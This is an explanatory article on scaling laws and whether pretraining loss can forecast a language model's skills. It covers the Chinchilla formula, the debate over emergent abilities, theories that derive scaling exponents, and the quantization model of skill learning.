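# Can pretraining loss predict what a language model will be able to do?

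## Pretraining loss, skills and the gap between them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers make the model mainly by pretraining. They run it over billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. A large run costs so much that developers can usually afford it only once, so they would like to know beforehand what the model will be able to do.

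Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss, its average prediction error on text, rather well. The loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computation grow, and a curve fitted to small models gives a fair estimate for a much larger one. Researchers call the fitted curve a scaling law. But the curve doesn't show whether the model will be able to answer questions in Persian, find a bug in a program or help somebody break into a computer network. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was an early description of this problem. It argued that developers and policymakers struggle to anticipate what a new model will do once it is in use because loss on a broad range of text is predictable but specific capabilities are not.

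### What the loss measures

If a model assigns probability q to the token that comes next in a text, its loss on that token is −ln q. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 4.6 when q is 0.01. These losses are measured in nats. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average loss per token over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

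No model can bring it to zero, because people do not write predictably. After "Monday, Tuesday," nearly everybody continues in the same way, but after "My sister works as a" there are hundreds of reasonable next words. Write p(w) for the probability that a human writer continues with the word w, and q(w) for the model's probability. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss as follows:

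Σ p(w) ln 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) ln 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) ln p(w)/q(w)

The sum containing only p is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The sum comparing p with q is the excess entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the writers'. In scaling laws, entropy corresponds to the irreducible loss and excess entropy to the reducible loss.

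The reducible part of the loss reflects everything a model has yet to learn. For example, anyone who can multiply knows which digit comes after "31 × 7 =", so that digit has zero entropy. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, its loss on that digit is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and all of it is reducible.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the AI company DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a single formula to the final losses:

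L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L the loss in nats per token. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches as N and D grow without limit. A/N^0.34 is the penalty for having a finite network, and B/D^0.28 the penalty for training it on finite data for a finite number of steps. (Arora and Goyal print 1.61 for E, which does not match the original.)

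Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.34 is then about 4,870 and D^0.28 about 2,520, so the finite network adds 0.083 nats to the loss and the finite data adds 0.163. The reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats and the total loss about 1.94. The formula implies that Chinchilla gives the true next token about 78% of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it, as a geometric mean over tokens.

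Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, follows from the same two quantities. For every token the model reads, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes another 4. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. Making both N and D ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, but it cuts the reducible loss by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Arora and Goyal warn against judging progress by the total loss because most of it is the entropy of language, which does not depend on the model.

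Nobody can observe the split directly. As Arora and Goyal note, the text alone does not show how much of a model's loss on a word comes from the writer's freedom to choose and how much from what the model has not learned, so the floor in a scaling law is an extrapolation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Their results differed because the original optimiser had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla researchers later confirmed. With the new constants, the same 70-billion-parameter model has a total loss of about 1.97, hardly different from before, but a reducible loss of only 0.16 nats, over a third less. The constants also depend on the architecture, the data and the tokenisation, and they come from a 2022 fit,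 so no one should use them to predict the loss of a current model. The form of the law, a floor plus terms that shrink as powers of N and D, has lasted better.

### What an average leaves out

In the multiplication example, if one token in a million is a digit that only a model able to multiply could predict, then acquiring that skill lowers the pretraining loss by 2.3 millionths of a nat, which is too little to see on a loss curve. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on pretraining methods, treats a difference in loss as non-trivial only when it exceeds 0.01. To change the average loss by that much, the skill would have to help on about one token in 230. A skill's use frequency is the share of training tokens it helps predict, and many of the skills people worry about or hope for in a model have a use frequency far below one in 230.

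Models with the same loss can therefore have different skills. If two models are alike except that one can multiply and the other can follow chess notation, and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the same share of tokens, their losses are equal. A third model could lack both skills and still match that loss by predicting commas slightly better. *Nexus* and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) both report real cases of models with similar loss that performed differently on other tests.

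Tokens in real text contribute unevenly to a model's mean loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss of models of several sizes on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but added little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the models were badly wrong or the text was unpredictable. A fall in the mean may therefore come from a minority of hard tokens, and the mean does not show which ones.

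The Chinchilla results contain a coarser example. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, which has about two and a half times as many parameters, on a public collection of text from many sources. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows a comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every kind of text, from patents to court opinions, but worse on mathematics problems (1.11 against 1.04) and clearly worse on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system (1.03 against 0.86). Ranking the two models by overall loss would have given the wrong order for those two subjects.

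### Emergence, and whether the metric creates it

Researchers usually measure a model's skills with downstream tasks, which are tests other than next-token prediction, such as exam questions, arithmetic or programming problems. On many of these tasks, scores do not improve as smoothly as the loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As training compute grows, scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance over several orders of magnitude and then rise well above it.

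Wei and colleagues list many abilities that appeared only above some threshold of training compute. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different kind of network, but this proved unnecessary. Google's PaLM, a model of the same kind as GPT-3, rose above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Wei and colleagues add that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better data may lower it.

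The reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose the loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly with model size, so that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

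| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Most of the improvement in loss comes between the top two rows, but most of the improvement in score comes between the bottom two. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls steadily. The other half of the argument is that a low score can look like zero on a small test. With a hundred questions, the weakest model would probably get none right and appear to have no ability.

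The same arithmetic makes a famous case look less sudden. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat the answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each figure, or roughly 22%, 43% and 93%. These per-digit figures show no sharp jump, given that the last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between.

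Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by token errors instead of exact matches, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

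This is a strong result about how scores work, but it may not rule out emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of it. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved while the score was still near chance. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long string to get right. Smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the use of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores 1.5 on average if the right answers are evenly spread, while one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. The score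 can therefore improve greatly, and possibly very smoothly, between two models that both ignore the question. The paper finds that tipping points on MMLU and on a Chinese exam remain under continuous metrics.

The argument assumes that the probability of a right token rises smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent experiments in which it rose abruptly during training. The tasks had one-token answers, such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, so L was 1 and exact-match scoring did not multiply probabilities across tokens. Yet the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Models that differed only in their random starting point jumped at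 quite different times, and some never did. Larger models jumped earlier on average and more reliably. These results show that a smooth loss curve does not guarantee a smooth rise in probability on a particular task. They do not show that Wei's curves were right, because the jumps occurred over the course of training rather than with increasing model size, and the models had at most 410 million parameters.

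Randomness also complicates the curves over model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition hundreds of times per size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one network per size, as developers do, would often see a sudden leap. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of loss. The same split appeared when the researchers partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, retraining it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. On this view, a forecast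 should give the probability that a skill appears and the expected score if it does. Nobody has checked whether frontier models behave this way, because that would mean repeating the most expensive training runs in the world.

The choice of metric probably explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reaches this conclusion and adds that it remains open which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Michaud and colleagues go further and treat skills themselves as discrete, either learned or not. To check a single claim, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

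A change in score can matter even if it is an "artefact of the metric". A program with one wrong line may not run, and a user who needs all ten tokens right gets very little from a model at the top of the table but a good deal from one at the bottom. The harsh metric is the relevant one for that user. Schaeffer and colleagues' method for predicting the change is to measure the probability per token in small models, extrapolate it, and convert it into a score. This works only if the probability per token changes predictably with scale.

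### From training compute to harm

To predict a model's danger from the planned amount of training compute, one must predict loss from compute, skill from loss, task score from skill, and real-world harm from task score.

Predicting loss from compute is the most reliable of these steps, though less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute. The formula had fitted the complete data well, but its forecasts got worse the further it extrapolated. An error of 0.03 nats would be under 2% of Chinchilla's total loss but about an eighth of its reducible loss, so a forecast can look excellent on the usual plot and still be rather imprecise about the reducible loss, which is the part that matters.

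Predicting a model's skills from its loss requires an account of which skills appear as the loss falls, and in what order. The scaling law doesn't provide one, because it predicts only the average loss. A mistake in this step would also be the hardest to notice, since a model can gain a rare skill without a noticeable change in its loss.

A model's score on a task depends not only on its skill but also on the scoring rule, the number of questions, the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer. In the retraining experiment by Zhao and colleagues, many of the half-billion-parameter models scored near 0% on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have given 25%, because they had not learned to reply with one of the offered letters. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of what they had learned about history or law.

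Harm is even harder to predict from pretraining loss than skill is. A model that does well on a virology exam may not be useful in a laboratory, and one that solves security puzzles may not be able to break into a defended network. Harm also depends on factors that scaling laws leave out: who uses the model, with which tools, against what safeguards, and any training after pretraining, which can add capabilities that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

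Some forecasters model the links one at a time. Others fit a curve directly from compute to a benchmark score and hope that the relationships in between will continue to hold. Evaluating any theory or fitted model therefore means identifying which of the four links it models and which it assumes.

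## Theories that derive the scaling exponent of the loss

Developers normally estimate the scaling exponent, the power at which the reducible loss falls as a resource grows, by fitting a curve. Several research groups have tried instead to derive it from one or two numbers, such as the dimension of the data or the rate at which correlations between words fade with distance. A successful theory would explain why the loss is predictable, and perhaps where the curve stops. It would not identify which skills a model will have, because skills are not among its inputs.

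Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many parameters are needed to lower the loss. With the Chinchilla formula's exponent of 0.34 for parameters, halving the part of the loss due to the network's finite size takes about eight times as many parameters. With the exponent of 0.076 that OpenAI researchers reported for language models in 2020, which the early theories were meant to explain, it takes about nine thousand times as many.

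### Cutting up the data manifold

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that a trained network compresses its input. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but a network that sorts photographs may keep only a handful of numbers that matter for the task. The combinations of values these numbers can take form the data manifold, and its dimension d is the number of independent directions on it. The network has to approximate a function on this manifold, and more parameters let it do so in finer detail.

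Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into small cubes of side s, using about one parameter for each. The number of parameters N is then about s^−d. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, so their error within each small cube comes from the curvature of the true function and is proportional to s^2. When errors are small, both squared error and excess entropy grow as the square of the error. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to s^4, or N^(−4/d), and the scaling exponent is 4/d.

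Halving s cuts the loss sixteenfold but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many in 4 dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40. This would also explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes, because when d is large, even an enormous increase in size changes the resolution only modestly.

To test the idea, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the exponent α from students of different sizes, and d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. They found that 4/α was close to d, and simple image classifiers also fitted the theory. Language did not fit nearly as well. In a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, they measured a dimension of at least 90, whereas an exponent of 0.076 implies 53. They consider this consistent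 with the theory, since 4/d is strictly a lower limit, and the exponent can be higher when the function has a simple structure that makes it easier to approximate.

The mismatch may be worse than it looks, because the figure of 0.076 comes from a fit that assumed an irreducible loss of zero. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of the Pythia family of models and found that leaving out the irreducible loss cut the exponent by about half. With an exponent like Chinchilla's 0.34, the implied dimension would be only 12. The inequality still holds, but we learn little about language from it because it accommodates both 53 and 12.

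In a student-teacher experiment relevant to skills, Sharma and Kaplan built teachers whose output was the sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The whole manifold had about nine dimensions, but the exponent matched the dimension of the six-input part alone. Somebody who knew only the exponent could not tell that the three-input function existed, let alone whether the student had learned it.

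### Error as a sum over eigenmodes

The manifold argument is rough, but mathematicians can solve the problem rigorously for kernel regression, a classical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. A very wide network, with one standard choice of starting weights, behaves like kernel regression because its internal features hardly change during training and it learns only how to combine them. The kernel is the measure of similarity. It has eigenmodes, which are fixed patterns over the inputs whose sum can represent the function the network has to learn. Each eigenmode has an eigenvalue, which is large for patterns that the network learns easily.

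Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, wrote the expected error as a sum with one term for each eigenmode and derived how each term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The terms for modes with large eigenvalues shrink first. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the modes are waves of increasing frequency. When d is large, a network trained on about d^2 examples has learned the waves of frequency below 2, is learning those of frequency 2 and has not begun to learn those of higher frequency. Their formulas closely matched simulations on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits.

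The loss follows a power law if the eigenvalues do. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), the i-th eigenvalue is i^−(1+α). Roughly, a network with D training examples has learned the first D modes, and its remaining error is the sum of the later eigenvalues, which is proportional to D^−α. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. The same calculation works for the number of parameters. For a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional manifold, α is proportional to 1/d in the typical case, which recovers Sharma and Kaplan's result.

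These exponents apply to whichever resource is scarce. If data is scarce and the network grows, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, regardless of the dataset. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both kinds of exponent occur together, one for the scarce resource and one for the plentiful one. Only the exponent for the scarce resource depends on details of the dataset and the model.

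The derivation explains the power law in the loss by a power law in the eigenvalues, which then needs its own explanation. Natural images have such a spectrum, and *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows that the spectrum keeps the same exponent after a layer of random features. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a model in which the data come from a hidden space of finite size. The model produced a scaling law when the data had a power-law spectrum, but not when the data were independent random numbers. Once the number of parameters or examples exceeded the size of the hidden space, the loss stopped following the power law. Forecasters would want to know where that point lies for text, since a fitted curve doesn't show it, but Maloney and colleagues leave the question open.

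An eigenmode is a pattern determined by the kernel and the distribution of inputs. Eigenmodes are a little like skills, in that a network learns them in a definite order and each accounts for a share of the error, but there is no reason why the ability to translate Persian should correspond to one mode or to any well-defined group of them. The equations of Bordelon and colleagues could in principle forecast the error on a single task, because they take as input the task's weight on each mode. Bahri and colleagues average over random tasks when they derive the exponent, so it does not depend on the particular task.

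### An exponent from the statistics of language

Language models change their internal features during training, so kernel theories are an uncertain guide to them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent from the text instead. This exponent applies when the model is large enough and trains for long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance. Their formula uses two properties of the text.

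One property is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues count how much more or less often the two occur n places apart than they would by chance. They put these differences in a matrix and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix and falls as n^−β. The other property is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the previous n tokens are known. It falls towards a floor as n grows, and the gap above the floor shrinks as n^−γ.

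The derivation takes three steps:

1. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2). A real correlation at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than that, so the model can use tokens up to a distance of about n* = D^(1/(2β)). They call n* the prediction horizon.
2. They assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything inside the horizon. Its loss is then roughly the conditional entropy of a reader who knows n* tokens.
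3. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to (n*)^−γ, which is D^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent is γ/(2β).

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
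| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. On both corpora, the loss fell at about the predicted rate. The 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and all 8 points on WikiText.

A stricter test is to measure the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens, n. These curves differ widely, since a model needs more data before it can benefit from a longer context. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves nearly coincided, and on both corpora the agreement generally got worse with values of β outside the measured range. They also checked the assumption that learning is fast inside the horizon, and found that for contexts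 of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law, as the theory requires.

This is the best match so far between a derived exponent and real language models, and the researchers got it without fitting anything to the learning curves. But the theory still requires training models, because nobody can count all the contexts of length n in a corpus. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of models trained on the largest samples. The formula gives the slope of the curve but not its height, which may differ between architectures.

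A further doubt is that the researchers plot and rescale the whole loss in these tests, without first subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues, who include a floor in their fits, get a data exponent of about 0.5 for small transformers on educational web pages. The corpora differ, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but much of the gap may come from the fitting method. The match might still hold after subtracting a floor, since γ would change too.

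It is also unclear how far the result extends. Even with the largest samples, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations fade at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first rate. Ten thousand times as much text would extend the horizon to thousands of tokens, where the formula would need a different β. Cagnetta and colleagues ask whether the account still holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

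### Do the data need power laws?

All of these theories assume a power law (or, in the manifold case, a smooth function on a space of fixed dimension) and derive a power law from it. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether such an assumption is necessary. They generated training "text" from random walks on a random graph of 8,192 nodes joined by about 53,000 randomly placed links. At each step, the walker moves to a neighbouring node, each with equal probability, and the sequence of nodes is the text. No node is much more common than the others and correlations decay exponentially, so nothing in the data follows a power law.

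Small transformers trained on these walks still produced scaling laws, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law with a floor fitted the losses much better than an exponential, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. An exponential is a weak comparison and the models were tiny, but a theory that requires power laws in the data cannot explain this result. A power law in the loss is also not enough to show that a text contains skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

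The researchers then made the text gradually more like language. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of word pairs in web text, then on the output of one-layer and two-layer language models. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for the word-pair sequences, 0.55 for the one-layer model's output and 0.50 for the two-layer model's, while the data exponent stayed close to 0.5. For real web text, the parameter exponent depended on how the researchers scaled the starting weights and learning rates with the width of the network. It was about 0.35 with the standard method and about 0.5 with a newer one. They regard that comparison as preliminary, but if it holds up, no theory can derive the parameter exponent from the text alone.

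Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the manifold account applies to language, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold. Sharma and Kaplan could reply that their manifold lies in the network's activations, not the raw text. But then one must train a network before measuring its manifold, which makes the theory harder to use for forecasting.

### From Zipf's law to a limit on the exponent

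*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves upper limits on the scaling exponents, starting from word frequencies. Zipf's law states that the k-th most common word has a frequency of roughly k^(−1/b), where b is a little below 1. Under certain conditions, this implies Heaps' law, which states that a text of t words contains about t^b different words, so new words appear more and more slowly. If each new word adds some information that the earlier text did not contain, then the total entropy of the text has a part that also grows as t^b, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. It follows from this growth that the data exponent is at most 1 − b and the parameter exponent at most (1 − b)/b, however good the training method.

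To get from words to information, Dębowski uses an artificial source called a Santa Fe process, which Hutter also used in his 2021 learning curve theory. Each token is a numbered fact together with its value, such as "fact 318 is 1". Some facts come up more often than others, and in the simplest version their values are set by coin flips. A reader cannot predict a fact's value the first time it appears but knows it from then on. The last theorem is more general and does not need this construction, though Dębowski admits that its treatment of training compute is fragile.

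Estimates from text compression put b at about 0.8, which would limit the data exponent to 0.2 and the parameter exponent to 0.25. The Chinchilla exponents, 0.28 and 0.34, exceed these limits, so either 0.8 is too high for the text that Chinchilla trained on, or one of the assumptions fails for real models. Cagnetta and colleagues' assumption about conditional entropy is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis with γ equal to 1 − b. This gives a limit of 0.325 on TinyStories, and their predicted exponent of 0.185 is well below it.

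### Same exponent, different skills

A model can learn different things from two bodies of text that share all these statistics. For example, reversing every coin flip in a text generated by the Santa Fe process gives each fact the opposite value, but leaves word frequencies, vocabulary growth, entropy and the whole loss curve, including its exponent, unchanged. A model trained on the original text would be wrong about every fact it had learned if it were tested on the reversed text. Similarly, two random graphs with equal numbers of nodes and links should give nearly identical loss curves, but learning the routes through one does not help with the other.

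The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues suggests that even in real text, the statistics that determine the scaling exponent are not closely tied to content. Suppose one token in ten thousand comes from chemistry textbooks, and somebody replaces those passages with equally difficult ones about chess openings. Neither β nor γ would change noticeably, because β reflects the strongest correlations in the corpus, which come mostly from common words, and γ reflects an average over all tokens. But a model trained on the new corpus would have a chance to learn some chess instead of some chemistry.

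Bahri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, by merging the classes into broader categories. The networks' performance depended on the number of categories, but the data exponent did not. When they kept the classes the same and added noise to the images in a similar collection, the exponent changed considerably. So the task and the exponent can change independently. Theories that represent skills explicitly have the same problem, since in the quantization model missing skills can provably leave the exponent unchanged.

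A higher exponent doesn't mean greater ability either. TinyStories has a higher predicted exponent than WikiText, but a model trained on simple stories would be a poor choice for answering questions about history.

The prediction horizon comes closest to describing what a model can do, because it could rule some skills out. If a skill depends on linking words a thousand tokens apart, a model with a horizon of thirty tokens should not be able to learn it from text. But the horizon doesn't show which of the other skills a model has learned, and it may not be a firm limit. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks trained on artificial hierarchical data can learn from fewer examples than the theory requires.

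### What a theory of deep learning would cover

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026), written by fourteen researchers including Bordelon and Michaud, argues that results such as these are the beginnings of a "learning mechanics" for neural networks. Like the mechanics of moving bodies, it would make quantitative, testable predictions, in this case about training, internal representations, final weights and average performance. The researchers hope that it will reduce trial and error in training, help developers to design datasets and give safety research firmer foundations. Developers can already use theory to tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one.

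They write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They think no existing theory can reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, although they cite the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. They list the problem among ten that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade.

A theory that predicted every scaling exponent correctly would still need a further theory, which does not yet exist, to get from the loss to a capability. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and losses is too zoomed in to capture it. They reply that deep learning needs study at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics corresponds to physics, while a model's capabilities, personality and goals belong to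 psychology, which they describe as the level farthest from physics. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside trained networks, to connect the two, but they describe that field as still largely qualitative.

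## Skills learned one by one in order of frequency: the quantization model

Unlike the theories above, the quantization model derives the scaling law from skills. It treats a language model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills. A few help with a large share of text, while most help only rarely, and a model learns them one at a time, starting with those it can use most often. How fast the loss falls depends on how quickly the frequency of use drops along the list. If this is right, anyone who knows how often a skill is useful can estimate how much training a model needs to learn it.

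### Hutter's memorising learner

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) used a deliberately simple model to explain why the error of neural networks falls so slowly with more data. In statistical theory, the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data normally falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1/2 or 1. But researchers had measured exponents below 1/2 for neural networks. Hutter conjectured that the data must be unboundedly complex, so there is always more to learn.

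In his model, each training example is an item with a label, such as a word and its part of speech. The learner writes every pair it meets into a table. It answers correctly if the item is already in the table, and makes an error if not. If item i turns up with probability p_i, the chance of an error after D examples is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^D

Each term is the probability that the next item is i, multiplied by the probability that i has not turned up before.

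The shape of the learning curve depends on how common the items are. With 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially, from 37% after 1,000 examples to less than 0.01% after 10,000. If the frequencies instead follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), then after D examples the learner has met most of the items that are more common than one in D and few of the rarer ones. Its error is roughly the combined probability of the rarer items, which is proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). If α is 1, a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also finds an exponential curve for equal frequencies and a power law for unequal ones.

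Hutter also tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but with more data the error fell faster than the fitted law, because a finite text has a finite vocabulary. He called his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believed it captured a true reason for the scaling laws in data. The model does not cover scaling with parameters or training compute.

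### From use frequencies to a scaling law

Michaud and colleagues kept the argument from frequency but replaced the items in the table with skills that a neural network learns. They call each skill a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in indivisible amounts. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. For example, a model that has to continue "2534 + 7261 =" does better by learning addition than by memorising every possible sum.

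They make three conjectures, which together they call the quantization hypothesis:

1. Many prediction problems, including language modelling, break down into a countable set of quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and the set of quanta it has learned determines its performance.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in that order. A larger model gets further down the same list.
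3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α).

The claim that use frequencies follow a power law is about text, and could be true even if networks learned everything gradually. The claim that skills are learned in order of frequency is a strong one, because it implies that a larger model has every skill a smaller one has.

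The scaling law follows in five steps:

1. Let p_k = k^−(1+α)/Z be the use frequency of the k-th quantum, where Z is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Assume for simplicity that each token depends on exactly one quantum.
2. Assume that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ nats, for every quantum.
3. A model that has learned the first n quanta still loses Δ nats on every token that depends on a later one. Its reducible loss is therefore Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …), which is approximately Δ × n^−α/(αZ).
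4. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta. With enough data, the reducible loss is then proportional to N^−α, so the exponent for parameters is α.
5. If a network needs τ examples to learn a quantum, then the last one it learns from D tokens is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and the reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent for data is α/(1+α), the same as Hutter's.

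With α = 0.35, a model with ten times as many parameters can store ten times as many quanta, which cuts the reducible loss by 55%. Ten times as much data lets a model learn 5.5 times as many quanta, which cuts it by 45%. The exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters because a rarer quantum takes more data to learn but no more parameters to store.

Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Learning a rare quantum may well reduce the loss by more nats on each token that needs it than learning a common one, since a model without it gives the right token very little probability. Michaud and colleagues worked out a case of this kind and got the same power law with a small logarithmic correction. Requiring many examples to learn a quantum, rather than the single example Hutter's learner needed, makes the curve less noisy.

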